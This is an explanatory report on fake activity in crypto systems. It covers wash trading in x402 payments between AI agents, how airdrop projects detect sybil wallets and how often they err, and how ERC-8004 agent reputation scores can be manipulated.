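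The Block's *NFT wash trading volumes on Ethereum marketplaces hit lowest level* (2024) reports that wash trading made up 1.8% of volume on two days in January 2024, down from 36.2% on 1 January 2023. The Block's analyst Rebecca Stevens gave three reasons: LooksRare and X2Y2 had begun to phase out their rewards, Blur was trying to filter wash traders out of its airdrop, and marketplace tokens had lost value. The first and third reduce R. The shrinking NFT market can't explain the fall, since less genuine trading would have raised the fake share if rewards had stayed the same. Blur's filtering may also have helped, but it overlapped with the other two changes, and nobody has measured its effect separately.

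## How much of the payment traffic between AI agents is fake?

Between September 2025 and June 2026, at least a fifth of the x402 payments on Base were fake, and they accounted for more than half of the money paid. Ling and colleagues reached these minimums by counting only payments that provably left the money where it started, such as a wallet paying itself. Another 64% of payments moved within groups of wallets that had a common funder or similar links. Whether those were fake depends on why somebody made them, which the ledger doesn't show. Other estimates of the suspicious share of payments range from 13% to 64%, but they cover different months, chains and kinds of payment.

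### What counts as an x402 payment

Xiong and colleagues treat any count of the type of USDC transfer that x402 relies on as an upper bound on x402 payments, because many other businesses use the same type. Ling and colleagues found 140.3 million of these transfers on Base, worth $772 million. Thirty known x402 facilitators had submitted 136.7 million of them, worth $44.1 million. The remaining transfers, about 2.5% of the total, carried 94% of the money and had no known link to x402.

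The broad definition can give very large totals. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted every such transfer on five chains in August. Ninety percent of the money was on Arbitrum, where nearly all of it passed through one contract that moves USDC between chains.

According to CryptoRank's *Analysts temper hype on x402, agentic AI commerce growth*, Bloomberg reported on 7 March that agents had paid $24 million in 30 days, a figure from the x402 protocol's own website. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compared this with about $3 million from the data company Allium for the same period, and $1.6 million from Artemis, another data company, which had removed suspected wash trades.

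Most of the gap between $24 million and $3 million may have nothing to do with wash trading, because the website was probably still showing figures from late 2025. According to *Half of x402's Transaction Volume Is Artificial* (Vaughn, 2026), an article apparently written by an AI, the website counted 75.41 million payments in 30 days. Base had only 25.3 million payments from January to 23 June 2026, and Solana, another major chain for x402, had 49.5 million in the whole of Ling and colleagues' study. In November 2025, Base alone had 64.3 million.

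### Artemis's secret rule

Lucas Shin, an analyst at Artemis, built the best-known filter for fake x402 payments. As Levine describes it, the filter flags wallets that repeatedly pay themselves or cycle money between addresses. Suppose Tom, the NFT wash trader, opens a paid web service. He could pay the service from the same wallet that collects its income. Or he could fund 100 wallets, have them pay the service, and send the money back to them for more purchases. In both cases the ledger shows thousands of purchases and Tom still has his money.

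CryptoRank reports that in December 2025 Shin linked about 48% of x402 transactions and 81% of their dollar volume to this kind of gaming. Some of this activity came from developers testing their products, so a correctly flagged transaction isn't always fraudulent. According to the research firm Four Pillars, Artemis flagged an average of 63.94% of transactions from 9 November 2025 to 7 February 2026, with a one-day peak of 90.21%.

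Artemis keeps the detailed rule private because, according to Four Pillars, projects could otherwise try to evade it. That is a reasonable worry, but the secrecy means outsiders can't rerun the filter, count the honest sellers it flags, or tell whether a change in the fake share comes from the traffic or the rule.

Artemis seems to have changed what it counts. Its running total in December was over $335 million, and removing 81% leaves about $64 million. In a later report with Visa, Artemis put x402's volume from its launch in May 2025 to 21 April 2026 at $15.0 million, excluding wash and test activity. A running total can't fall from $64 million to $15 million under one method. Four Pillars notes that Artemis has kept refining its filter, and the December total may also have included transfers unrelated to x402.

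NFT marketplaces had the same argument. Unchained reports that when CryptoSlam's filter removed about half of Blur's sales revenue, Blur called the method opaque and told people to use another analyst's dashboard.

### Following the money back to its funder

Ling and colleagues, who published their rule, argue that checking whether the money ever reaches someone outside the payer's control is the only older wash-trading test that still works well on agents. An ordinary sale doesn't require the seller to keep sending its income back to the wallet that funded its customers.

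They sorted the 136.7 million payments on Base into three groups:

| Group | What puts a payment there | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or no money ever leaves a linked group of wallets | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and seller are in the same linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | No link found between payer and seller | 15.02% | 29.09% |

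Three wallets made more than 90% of the fictitious payments. They paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of each other. Self-payments totaled about $23 million over the whole study, so if the website's $24 million dates from late 2025, these three wallets may account for most of it.

The internal group is less certain because some of its clusters are linked only by a shared funder. If all of those clusters were innocent, the first two groups' combined share of payments would fall from 85% to 72%. Roy, in *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*, presents that milestone as one of the clearest signs that machine payments are gaining traction. Even at 72%, most of those payments would have stayed among linked wallets.

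Ling and colleagues estimate that the genuine economy was worth between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure includes all the money that isn't provably fictitious. The lower one includes only the unattributed money that reached a service listed in the Bazaar, Coinbase's catalogue. The genuine total could be lower still, because a listed seller could buy from itself with wallets that have no visible link to it.

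To narrow the range, the team had seven people judge 500 payers by their behaviour, then trained models on the 438 cases where a clear majority agreed. The models classed 88% of the unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured ones. But the judges had no ground truth either, and Ling and colleagues warn that the labels may reflect a stereotype of what a fake payer looks like.

Artemis appears to be much more lenient about payment counts. The Visa report accepts 109.6 million payments by April, but the unattributed payments on Base and all payments on Solana totaled only 70 million even by June. Polygon, the other main chain, probably wasn't busy enough to make up the difference, so Artemis seems to have accepted tens of millions of payments that Ling and colleagues class as internal.

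### Bookkeeping that looks like wash trading

The largest internal cluster belongs to lnpay, the payment gateway of AIsa, a platform that sells data to agents. On Base, one source funded 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's wallet and none to outside sellers. Lnpay's wallet received $415,765 and sent 98.34% of it back to that source.

AIsa also appears in Polygon's figures. Four Pillars found that 30 new wallets began paying an AIsa address on 18 January 2026, almost always exactly one cent at a time. These wallets made 91.8% of the 2.1 million x402 transactions it counted on Polygon by the end of the month. All 30 wallets slowed sharply on 1 February. Artemis had classed about 2.2 million Polygon transactions in those two weeks as real, so its filter must have let through most of these payments. Bitquery found the same address still collecting one-cent payments in August,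 5.7 million of them for a total of $57,115.

A closed loop of payments can have an innocent explanation. Suppose a platform sells $50 of credit by card, puts $50 of USDC in a wallet for the customer's agent, and has the agent pay the platform's own address for each request. The platform can then use the same USDC to fund the next customer's wallet. The requests and the customers are real, but the ledger shows a closed loop with one funder. Ling and colleagues accept this possibility and make no claim about any operator's intent. They still don't count such payments as evidence of adoption, just as nobody would count a payment processor's internal ledger entries as sales.

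Small fixed prices cause a similar problem. Firecrawl, one of Levine's examples, sells web scraping for one cent a query, so payments from its honest customers all look alike.

The published rules show how easily this can go wrong. x402watch's *Wash Filter Methodology* (2026) treats a seller as a wash farm if it meets three conditions:

- At least ten wallets have paid it in the past 30 days.
- At least 80% of them typically pay the same amount, or at least 70% made their first payment within the same half hour.
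- The wallets made similar numbers of payments, with a standard deviation of no more than half the average.

x402watch's *Wash Report* (2026) describes a service that this rule caught. Sixty wallets started within minutes of each other and made 78 or 79 payments each, nearly all of two cents, for a total of about $94. Now suppose 60 members of a farming cooperative install the same agent one morning, and each agent buys a wheat price from Grain Watch every hour for a cent. They would meet all three conditions too.

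A farmer who has read the rule could also avoid it. If half the wallets made 20 payments and half made 140, the standard deviation would be 75% of the average and the wallets would no longer meet the third condition, though another of x402watch's labels might still catch them. Artemis fears this kind of evasion. But publishing the rule also lets an honest seller see why x402watch flagged it and dispute the result. The site won't reverse the label, but it shows the seller's claim beside it.

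The time of day when payments are made is another clue to whether they are fake. Ling and colleagues scored how much each payer's activity varied over 24 hours, with 0 meaning no variation. Payers of services in the catalogue had a median score of 0.79, compared with 0.08 for the fictitious group and 0.12 for the internal one. The cooperative's agents, which buy every hour of the day, would also score close to 0.

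*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a study for the blockchain-monitoring company TRM Labs, used three simple screens to remove wallets paying themselves, bulk payments from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. These screens would keep AIsa's 337 wallets but remove a genuine new shop with nine customers.

The screens left $25.62 million of $52.7 million, and Hodge estimated that only 0.6% to 7.5% of what was left came from AI agents. The rest of the $25.62 million isn't necessarily fake, since anyone can write an ordinary script that pays through x402. The test also assumes that agents pay varying prices, so it would exclude an agent that always buys from Grain Watch.

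### Who did the measuring

The main estimates are below. All of them except Four Pillars' and x402watch's come with a total or an amount that remained after filtering.

| Source | Period and coverage | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artemis, in CryptoRank | To December 2025, several chains | 92 million payments, over $335 million | 52% of payments, 19% of value |
| Artemis, in Four Pillars | 9 November 2025 to 7 February 2026 | – | 36% of payments |
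| Artemis, in Levine | 30 days, reported in March 2026 | About $3 million (Allium) | $1.6 million |
| Artemis, in Visa | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | – | 109.6 million payments, $15.0 million |
| x402watch | 30 days to 2 May 2026 | – | 48.9% of volume |
| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026, Base | 136.7 million payments, $44.1 million | 15% to 79% of payments, 29% to 46% of value |
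| Ramji and colleagues | 23 March to 26 August 2026, 16 chains | – | 66.1 million payments, $6.1 million, with only self-payments removed |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026, three chains | 198.9 million payments, $52.7 million | $25.62 million |

The raw total is fairly reliable if it counts only known facilitators. Ling and colleagues found $53.2 million on Base and Solana together, close to Hodge's figure. The filtered figures vary much more. x402station (2026) flagged just 13.4% of the calls that Coinbase's catalogue recorded in 30 days, and describes its rule as "not proof of wash trading".

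Most of these estimates come from people with a commercial interest in the result. Ramji and colleagues work for Circle, which issues USDC, and Hodge found that USDC accounts for 99.6% of x402's value. Visa paid for the report with Artemis and contributed to a rival payment protocol. TRM Labs sells monitoring, and Hodge's article ends by recommending more of it. Bitquery sells the data it analysed, and x402station sells checks on individual services. Levine is a partner at a16z crypto, an investment firm that would benefit from a large agent market, so a low estimate of genuine payments is more persuasive from him than from a company that sells fraud detection. Ling and colleagues work at universities.

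### What did the fakers gain?

None of the x402 studies identifies a marketplace that pays users in proportion to their volume, as LooksRare did. Ling and colleagues describe weaker rewards. x402scan, a public site that tracks the protocol, ranks services by completed payments, and several projects promote their own tokens by citing payment counts. Nobody has measured how much a higher ranking or a bigger count is worth.

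Token launches brought speculative traffic. Buyers had to pay through x402 to mint the memecoin PING, and daily payments on Base jumped by about 1.5 million around its launch on 25 October 2025. These buyers weren't necessarily trading with themselves, but their payments aren't evidence that agents were buying services.

Expected airdrops are another possible motive, as they were on Polymarket, but the studies contain no direct evidence of this. The traffic also doesn't fit that motive well, because airdrop farmers usually want many wallets with a few transactions each. On Base, paying wallets fell from 175,234 in October to 46,791 in December, while average payments per wallet rose from 23 to 920.

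Low costs explain the fake payments better than the known rewards do. Unlike NFT reward farmers, x402 payers don't pay gas, so millions of tiny payments cost them almost nothing. Ling and colleagues estimate that facilitators spent about $356,000 on gas for all 136.7 million payments, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. A second estimate, based on more receipts, was $143,000. All but $6,917 of the money in the lnpay cluster's 31.6 million payments returned to the funder.

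Coinbase, whose facilitator had handled most of the payments, began charging for each one on 1 January 2026. Daily payments on Base fell by about 684,000 at that date, the largest lasting drop in the study. *AI Agents Were Supposed to Power a New Economy on Blockchain* (Hoang, 2026) cites Artemis figures of about 731,000 payments a day in December and 57,000 by February. The drop is consistent with people no longer faking payments when it costs money, but the large clusters were shutting down within days of the change, and a fee also discourages honest customers.

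The number of payments later recovered, but their total value didn't. In Ramji and colleagues' data, the daily average rose from about 270,000 payments to 620,000 after 21 June, while the daily value fell from about $43,000 to $34,000. Bitquery traced much of the summer traffic on Base to one wallet, which paid a single address 13.2 million times in 52 days. Twenty wallets funded by the same source submitted nine-tenths of Base's payments and paid the gas, and Bitquery couldn't identify their owner. The paying wallet used 183,820 different prices, as a customer of a metered service might, and the receiving address had sent out only six payments. The payer could be one very large customer, or an operator who controls both addresses and hasn't yet moved the money back.

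## How did airdrop projects find sybil wallets, and how often were they wrong?

Airdrop projects looked for wallets that got their money from the same place and did the same things with it. Hop, a service that moves tokens between blockchains, removed up to a third of the wallets that first qualified for its 2022 airdrop. The projects announced how many wallets they removed, but not how many of those belonged to honest users. Test results from a Binance study suggest that a typical detector would wrongly flag between 5,000 and 36,000 wallets in a group with 170,000 honest ones.

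### Why one person can pass for many

The term "sybil attack" comes from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, about peer-to-peer networks, in which many computers share work such as storing files. Keeping three copies of a file on three computers is no safer than keeping one if the same person runs all three. Douceur asked whether the members of such a network could prevent this by themselves.

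Douceur assumed that members know each other only through messages and that no trusted authority vouches for their identities. The model's other assumptions favor honest members, since every message arrives and nobody can break the encryption. Even so, the only direct way for two strangers to prove they are two people is to do something one person couldn't, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one computer needs for one.

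Douceur proved that a cheat with ten times the computing power of the weakest member can pass such tests as ten members. If the tests happen at different times, a cheat can pass as any number of members, because the same computer can take them one after another.

Having members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for it, five cheats can vouch for as many fakes as they like. Even a single cheat can gain extra identities if members do their checks at different times. In a network with 100 honest members where a newcomer needs ten to vouch for it, the cheat can show a different identity to each group of ten and end up with ten identities.

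Without an authority, the defence against sybils works only if everyone has nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at the same moment, and a newcomer needs more participants to vouch for it than there are cheats. Douceur thought no large system could meet these conditions.

Airdrop conditions are tests of resources, and they fail in the same ways. According to *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (Liu and Zhu, 2022), Hop required each wallet to make at least two transfers totaling at least $1,000. Someone with $1,000 could qualify many wallets by sending the money through Hop from one wallet, passing it to the next and repeating, while paying only the fees. If Hop had required all wallets to hold $1,000 at the same time, the student with 300 wallets would have needed $300,000, but anyone with that much could still have collected 300 rewards.

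### Why airdrops became the main test

*Airdrops* (Messias, Yaish and Livshits, 2023) cites an estimate that projects gave away $4.56 billion of tokens in 2023. The rules often favoured people who split their activity across several wallets. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, gave between 625 and 10,250 tokens to each of 583,137 wallets. Seventeen wallets receiving the minimum would together have received 10,625 tokens, more than the maximum for one wallet, so a heavy user could gain by posing as 17 light ones.

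A project that promises a fixed sum to every qualifying wallet can face unlimited costs, because farmers can keep adding wallets. Dividing a fixed total equally caps the cost, but farmers then take part of what honest users would have received. One farmer used more than 20,000 accounts and a fake exchange to qualify for tokens from ZKsync, another network built on Ethereum. The team at Linea, also built on Ethereum, found a flaw in its reward rules that would have let cheats claim more than a third of the NFTs it was giving away.

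### Funding trails and matching behaviour

Detection usually starts with tracing transfers between wallets, since every new wallet needs money for gas. Liu and Zhu looked for two patterns. In a star, one wallet sends money to all the others. In a chain, each wallet sends money to the next, as happens when one person reuses the same $1,000.

Honest users can also share a funder, so Liu and Zhu required matching behaviour as well. They listed every ordered pair of actions each wallet had taken, then divided the number of pairs two wallets shared by the total number of distinct pairs across both. Suppose one wallet sends tokens, deposits tokens for others to trade against, and stakes (locks up) others. Its three pairs are send–deposit, send–stake and deposit–stake. A second wallet does the same but adds a currency conversion after the first step as a disguise. It has six pairs, including the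 first wallet's three, so the similarity is 3/6, or 0.5.

A program then groups the wallets that are similar enough. Liu and Zhu tuned the cut-off separately for each blockchain, choosing the values that gave the neatest groups, though a neat group isn't proof that one person controls it. With the usual distance measure, the required similarity was about 0.6 on Arbitrum and 0.45 on Gnosis, another blockchain, so the program could link the two wallets in the example on Gnosis but not on Arbitrum.

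Some groups of wallets were hard to explain innocently. In one star, about 20 wallets had each moved roughly one token at a time between the same two blockchains, and several had moved amounts that matched to four decimal places. But withdrawals from an exchange also form a perfect star, and people who follow the same online tutorial take the same steps in the same order. Identical behavior by unrelated users would be a bigger problem among AI agents, because thousands of customers might run the same program.

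Luo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms*, checked how often these signs appear in 150 groups, containing 3,551 wallets, that people had reported to Hop and Hop had accepted. In 83 groups, one wallet had funded more than 80% of the others, and in 46, one wallet had collected money from more than 80% of the others. A detector that looked only for such a funder would have missed the other 67 groups. In about half the groups, most wallets had taken part in quick chains of transfers, with amounts within 1% of each other and no more than 30 minutes between steps.

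These signs are probably less common among sybils in general than among the reported ones, since people could report only what they noticed. A farmer who funded each wallet from an exchange and varied the steps would be less likely to appear in the data.

### Paying people to report sybils

Of the 43,058 wallets that first qualified for Hop's airdrop, the team removed 10,253, or 24%, as sybils. It then offered rewards to anyone who found more. If the 3,551 wallets in the accepted reports were all new to the team, Hop removed 32% of the original wallets in total. A year later, Hop's token holders approved shanefontaine's *[HIP-30] HOP Airdrop Sybil Hunter Distribution* (2023), which paid 35 hunters about 870,000 tokens, a quarter of the tokens their reports had saved. The payment was worth about $115,000 at the token's launch price.

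Rewards for reporting sybil wallets also gave people a reason to interfere with the reports. DL News describes a hunter who said someone had admitted to controlling 35 of the wallets in a report and offered a bribe to delete it. The attempted bribe is unusually good evidence that the report was right.

Luo and colleagues estimated that 104 of the 150 reported groups would have made a profit if nobody had caught them, which is probably too many. By the formula they describe, a wallet could multiply its basic reward by at most three for volume and two for being early, for a maximum of about $262. Nine of the ten largest rewards they list are above that because the multipliers for being early are greater than two, so either the description or the estimate is wrong. Even on their figures, 46 groups would have paid more in fees than they received, so farming an airdrop was less reliably profitable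 than farming LooksRare's trading rewards in its first days.

According to the proposal to pay the hunters, Arbitrum and Safe, a wallet provider, adopted parts of Hop's approach. Messias and colleagues warn that such searches can miss sybils, and they attribute the rapid selling of airdropped tokens to farmers. Recipients sent 28.64% of Arbitrum's tokens to exchanges in their first transfer. That share doesn't measure how many farmers got through, because honest recipients also sell free tokens.

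Optimism, also a network built on Ethereum, removed about 17,000 wallets from its first airdrop in 2022 and shared their 14 million tokens among the other recipients. Excluded wallets lost about 820 tokens on average, while the 160,603 wallets that claimed gained less than 90 each on average. This makes mistakes easy to tolerate, because a wrongly excluded person loses a lot and everyone else gains a little.

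Some users objected. The Defiant quotes one who had tested Optimism "on a few accounts, only to be called a sybil attacker". Because that person had run several wallets, a rule of one reward per person would have caught them too. But many people keep several wallets for ordinary reasons unrelated to airdrops, such as separating savings from spending.

Nansen allowed for this when it screened 1,297,203 wallets for another airdrop. It raised its thresholds to catch mainly large automated operations, typically with around 20 connected wallets, and still labelled 516,960 wallets, or 39.85%, as sybils. A higher threshold protects ordinary users with a handful of wallets, but it also lets someone with 15 wallets collect 15 rewards.

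### LayerZero's offer to confess

Almost 6 million wallets had used LayerZero, which passes messages between blockchains, by May 2024. LayerZero gave sybil users 14 days to report themselves and keep 15% of their tokens (Mitch, 2024, *Addressing Sybil Activity*). Those it identified afterwards would get nothing. Outsiders could then report wallets that LayerZero had missed, and would receive 10% of the tokens those wallets would have got.

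A farmer who confessed kept 15% of their allocation for certain, while one who stayed quiet kept all of it unless LayerZero or a hunter caught them. Luo and colleagues' model implies that confessing was worthwhile only if the farmer thought the chance of getting caught was at least 85%. About 100,000 wallets had confessed by 13 May, according to ForkLog (2024). Confessions aren't reliable ground truth, because an honest user who expected to be flagged had the same reason to confess.

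LayerZero's definition also went beyond one person with many wallets. Its examples of sybil activity included minting a "valueless" NFT just to move it between blockchains, sending one cent back and forth, and using certain apps popular with farmers. Someone with a single wallet could do these things without being a sybil in the sense used here, so whether LayerZero was wrong about them depends on the definition.

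The analytics firms Nansen and Chaos Labs helped draw up LayerZero's first list of potential sybils. The Defiant reports that the list named about 800,000 wallets and was mainly meant to stop hunters from claiming bounties on large clusters of fake accounts. LayerZero called the list preliminary and said it could remove wallets as it updated its methods.

LayerZero's bounty hunt was chaotic. Each report had to cover at least 20 wallets and use a method with "a low risk of misclassifying real users", and LayerZero's foundation alone decided the result. ForkLog's *LayerZero Labs Halts Public Hunt for Sybil Attackers* (2024) reported that more than 3,000 reports and 30,000 appeals arrived within a few hours, and that the company paused the programme. People filed the reports on GitHub, and some of the accused tried to get their accusers' accounts removed, but accusers could open new accounts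 and post new lists.

LayerZero's chief executive, Bryan Pellegrino, suggested requiring a deposit of 0.02 ether, then about $60, with each report. Even if accusers lost the deposit whenever a report failed, it might not have deterred much guessing. LayerZero made about 85 million tokens available at launch, then worth about $4 each, which averages about $265 for each of the 1.28 million wallets that qualified. A successful report on 20 average wallets would pay about $530, a tenth of the value of their tokens, so an accuser would profit if just over one report in ten succeeded.

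We can't tell how many accusations were wrong from the number of appeals, because a farmer loses nothing by appealing. Coinlive reported in June that accused users could still object and that Pellegrino had promised to delete incorrect reports. Coinlive expected the final list to exceed one million wallets.

According to The Block's *LayerZero's ZRO token faces mixed reactions as sybil crackdown continues* (2024), 1.28 million wallets qualified, only about a fifth of the total. Most of the other 4.7 million must have missed out for reasons other than being sybils, such as using LayerZero too little, because the expected list of sybils was far shorter than that.

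The Block reports that LayerZero carried 348,000 messages on the day before it took a snapshot of past activity to decide airdrop rewards, and 31,000 on 17 June. The fall of about 90% suggests that many users had come for the airdrop, but it doesn't show which wallets shared an owner. Traffic returned to about 300,000 messages in the week the token launched.

### How many honest wallets would a detector flag?

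*Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used labels that the accused could contest. Three of the five researchers work in the risk department of Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange. Their data came from an airdrop connected with the Binance Account Bound token, a non-transferable token that shows a customer has passed the exchange's identity checks.

Analysts picked out suspicious wallets, took back their rewards and let the owners appeal. The team counted a wallet as a confirmed sybil if its owner never appealed or if reviewers rejected the appeal. This gave 23,240 sybils among 193,701 wallets, or 12%. An honest user who missed the notice, or thought the reward too small to argue over, would also count as a sybil. The analysts used clustering to find suspects, so the labels also favor detectors that look for similar patterns.

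The team's own detector follows each wallet's transactions two steps in both directions and summarises them in 75 numbers, such as the time between the wallet's first gas money and its first airdrop activity. LightGBM, a machine-learning program that combines many small decision trees, then learns from the labelled cases which numbers indicate a sybil. The team compared its detector with a method from Trusta, a company that specialises in sybil detection. Trusta's method groups wallets by the transfers between them, then removes those whose behaviour doesn't fit.

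Trusta's method caught 81.6% of the sybils, and 79.6% of the wallets it flagged were sybils. The new detector caught 91.8%, and 94.3% of the wallets it flagged were sybils. If Trusta's method is typical, it would catch about 19,000 of the 23,240 sybils. It would flag about 23,800 wallets in total, including about 4,900 honest ones. Those would be 3% of the honest wallets and a fifth of the flagged wallets.

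This calculation assumes that 12% of the wallets in the test were sybils, as in the full data. The paper doesn't state the proportion in the test, but its other results suggest that about half were sybils. The paper reports an AUC for each detector, which is the chance that the detector rates a random sybil as more suspicious than a random honest wallet. If a detector answers only yes or no, its AUC is the average of the share of sybils it catches and the share of honest wallets it clears.

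One of the simpler detectors they tried, a single decision tree, caught 75.7% of the sybils and had an AUC of 0.737. Such trees often give only yes-or-no answers, so it must have wrongly flagged about 28% of the honest wallets. If only 12% of the test wallets had been sybils, about 27% of the wallets it flagged would have been sybils. The team reports 73%, which is what a test with equal numbers of sybils and honest wallets would produce. The other detectors' AUCs also fit an equal mix much better than a 12% share.

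The difference is large when applied to all 170,461 honest wallets:

| Detector | Sybils caught | Honest wallets flagged if the test was 12% sybils | Honest wallets flagged if the test was half sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusta's method | 19,000 | 4,900 | 35,600 |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 21,300 | 1,300 | 9,500 |

The last column is probably closer to the truth. It implies that nearly two-thirds of the wallets Trusta's method flags would be honest, because the full data have more than seven honest wallets for every sybil. Human review could correct some of these mistakes before anyone lost a reward. But a project that relied on the published 79.6% would expect only about one flagged wallet in five to be honest.

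### Borrowing another project's list

Some later projects disqualified the wallets on Hop's list of sybils. Liu and Zhu call this inappropriate because nobody can be sure that a wallet belongs to a sybil without evidence of matching behaviour and regular transfers.

Projects can save work by sharing sybil lists. If one person controlled 35 wallets when they used Hop, the same person probably controls them elsewhere, and a new project doesn't need to prove it again. But a project that reuses a list also inherits its mistakes. A user whom Hop wrongly flagged could lose several airdrops, and winning an appeal to Hop would help with the later ones only if those projects updated their copies. The project also inherits the list's definition of a sybil, which matters if that definition is as broad as LayerZero's.

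### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood is evidence that a different human is behind each account. It supplies the trusted authority missing from Douceur's model. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate sybils completely, but notes that the authority must somehow ensure each participant gets exactly one identity. Douceur's paper offers no method for doing that.

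Cheap identity checks verify very little. Gitcoin Passport, one of the services that Messias and colleagues discuss, scores users for tasks such as connecting social media accounts or holding some ether. A farmer can do these tasks for many accounts and, because many projects rely on the same few services, reuse the results across airdrops. Suppose the accounts needed to fake one person cost $50 and a typical airdrop pays $30. The farmer loses $20 by using the fake for one airdrop but makes $100 by using it for five.

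Stronger checks use identity documents or biometrics, but Messias and colleagues note that even biometric checks don't guarantee one account per person. The token in the Binance data was for customers who had passed identity checks, yet the analysts still labelled 12% of the wallets as sybils. Liu and colleagues don't explain why. People may have borrowed or bought other people's identities, or the analysts may have mislabelled many customers.

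Strict checks also burden honest users, who must trust a company with their documents or biometric data and lose access if it rejects them by mistake. The checks would be less useful for AI agents than for airdrops, because a firm may have good reasons to run 300 agents. Proof that one person controls them all doesn't show that any of them is a fake customer.

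## Can an AI agent's public reputation be trusted?

An AI agent's public reputation can't be trusted at face value. Anyone with a new wallet can rate almost any agent registered under ERC-8004, and on Base a rating costs about a quarter of a cent. Xiong and colleagues estimate that between 59% and 91% of the wallets that rated agents, depending on the blockchain, belonged to coordinated groups. The true share may be much lower, because their test can't distinguish one person's fake reviewers from strangers who got their first ether from the same exchange. Even if every reviewer were honest, the scores would be weak evidence, since most rated agents on Ethereum have had only one reviewer.

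### Three registries and one rule

ERC-8004's three registries are smart contracts, with separate copies on each blockchain that uses the standard. The identity registry issues the agents' NFTs, and the reputation registry stores feedback from clients. The validation registry would hold the results of independent checks, for example from someone who repeats an agent's work and has put up a deposit as security. Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry in operation on Ethereum, BSC or Base up to 13 May 2026.

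Each piece of feedback contains a number and up to two tags that describe what the number measures, such as uptime. It can also link to a file with details, including proof of payment. A client can mark a rating as withdrawn but can't erase it. Anyone can attach a reply, so an agent accused of keeping a customer's money can point to the refund.

The contract's only rule about who may leave feedback is that an agent's owner and authorised operators can't rate it. But the contract checks only addresses, so the owner of Grain Watch, the wheat-price agent, can make a new wallet, send it a little ether for gas, and use it to give Grain Watch any number of perfect ratings.

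Earlier drafts were stricter. In August 2025 De Rossi and colleagues proposed that an agent authorise each client to leave feedback when it accepted the client's job, and a later draft also limited scores to between 0 and 100. The contracts now running have neither rule. Authorisation would have kept out strangers with a grudge, but a dishonest agent could have authorised only its owner's spare wallets. De Rossi and colleagues wrote that authorisation would only partly reduce spam.

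### Who registers an agent

Few registrations lead to a working agent. Even on Base, the best of the three chains, only 15% of agents had a valid file that declared a service. Xiong and colleagues call these services live in their abstract, but they counted any service listed in the file, so some may not respond.

On Ethereum, 53% of agents pointed to no file, compared with 37% on Base and 9% on BSC. Most owners who added a file later did so within a day, so an identity still empty after a day will probably stay empty. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half the chain's total.

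*Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), a survey of how the two fields combine, distinguishes bulk registration by one wallet from registration by many wallets with one agent each, a pattern consistent with airdrop farming. Like OpenSea's cap on free minting, a limit on agents per wallet would hinder the first kind but not the second.

Xiong and colleagues also scored how complete each agent's file was and whether its owner had done anything with the registration after setting it up. They classed only 0.9% of agents as genuine on both counts. This figure underestimates how many agents work, because a reliable agent would fail the test if its owner never needed to change its file or answer a review.

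A good record may not describe the agent a client is about to hire. Ratings belong to the NFT, which the owner can sell, and the buyer can then run different software under the old ratings. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a review of blockchain payments for agents, argues that an identity should link the operator, the service address, the software version and the evidence of past behaviour. ERC-8004's registration file can hold some of this information, but the standard doesn't require it.

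### Four conditions for a useful score

Xiong and colleagues set out four conditions that an average rating must meet before a client can rely on it:

- The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A small group of reviewers can't move the average wherever it likes.
- Each rating reflects real dealings between the reviewer and the agent.
- Manipulating the average costs more than the manipulator can gain.

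They conclude that ERC-8004 meets none of them. The problem with scales is the easiest to see. Suppose one client gives Grain Watch 90 out of 100 for quality, another records 1 for "yes, it responded", and a third records a response time of 250 milliseconds. The standard allows all three entries, but their average, 113.7, is meaningless.

Ratings in different units and scales do get mixed together. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures, typically around 1,600. Separating ratings by tag doesn't always solve the problem, because reviewers may use different scales under the same tag. Among 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review", the median was 4 and the upper quartile was 86, so some reviewers apparently used a five-point scale and others a 100-point scale.

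The contract's averaging function makes the caller list which reviewers to include and lets the caller choose a tag. De Rossi and colleagues never intended clients to average all the ratings, though a careless reader would, as would a website that gave every agent a single score.

Agents registered on two chains give another sign that the scores don't measure quality. If they did, the same agents should tend to rank high on both chains. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents with feedback on BSC and Base and found a rank correlation of 0.05, where 1 would mean the same order on both chains and 0 no relationship. But nearly all the BSC scores were between 90 and 100, so there was little difference to rank, and the links between registrations on the two chains are the agents' own unverified claims.

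### How one rating moves an average

Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and somebody adds one more rating, x. The new average is (n × m + x)/(n + 1). To bring the average to any target t, the newcomer needs

x = (n + 1) × t − n × m.

If Grain Watch has nine ratings that average 80, a single rating of 230 raises the average to 95, and a single rating of −620 lowers it to 10. The contract accepts both, because it allows any number up to 10³⁸ in either direction. Even hundreds of honest ratings don't protect an agent from this. The most-rated agent in Xiong and colleagues' data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have lowered that average to zero.

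A website can prevent this attack by ignoring ratings outside 0 to 100. A cheat must then add ratings of 100 instead, and an agent with n ratings averaging m needs n × (90 − m)/10 of them to raise its average to 90. Grain Watch would need nine, but an agent with a single rating of 80 needs only one. Xiong and colleagues found that one was enough for the median agent on all three chains. Most agents have very few ratings to outweigh. TrustAgent's *Most ERC-8004 reputation is manufactured* (2026) reports a median of two per rated agent on Base.

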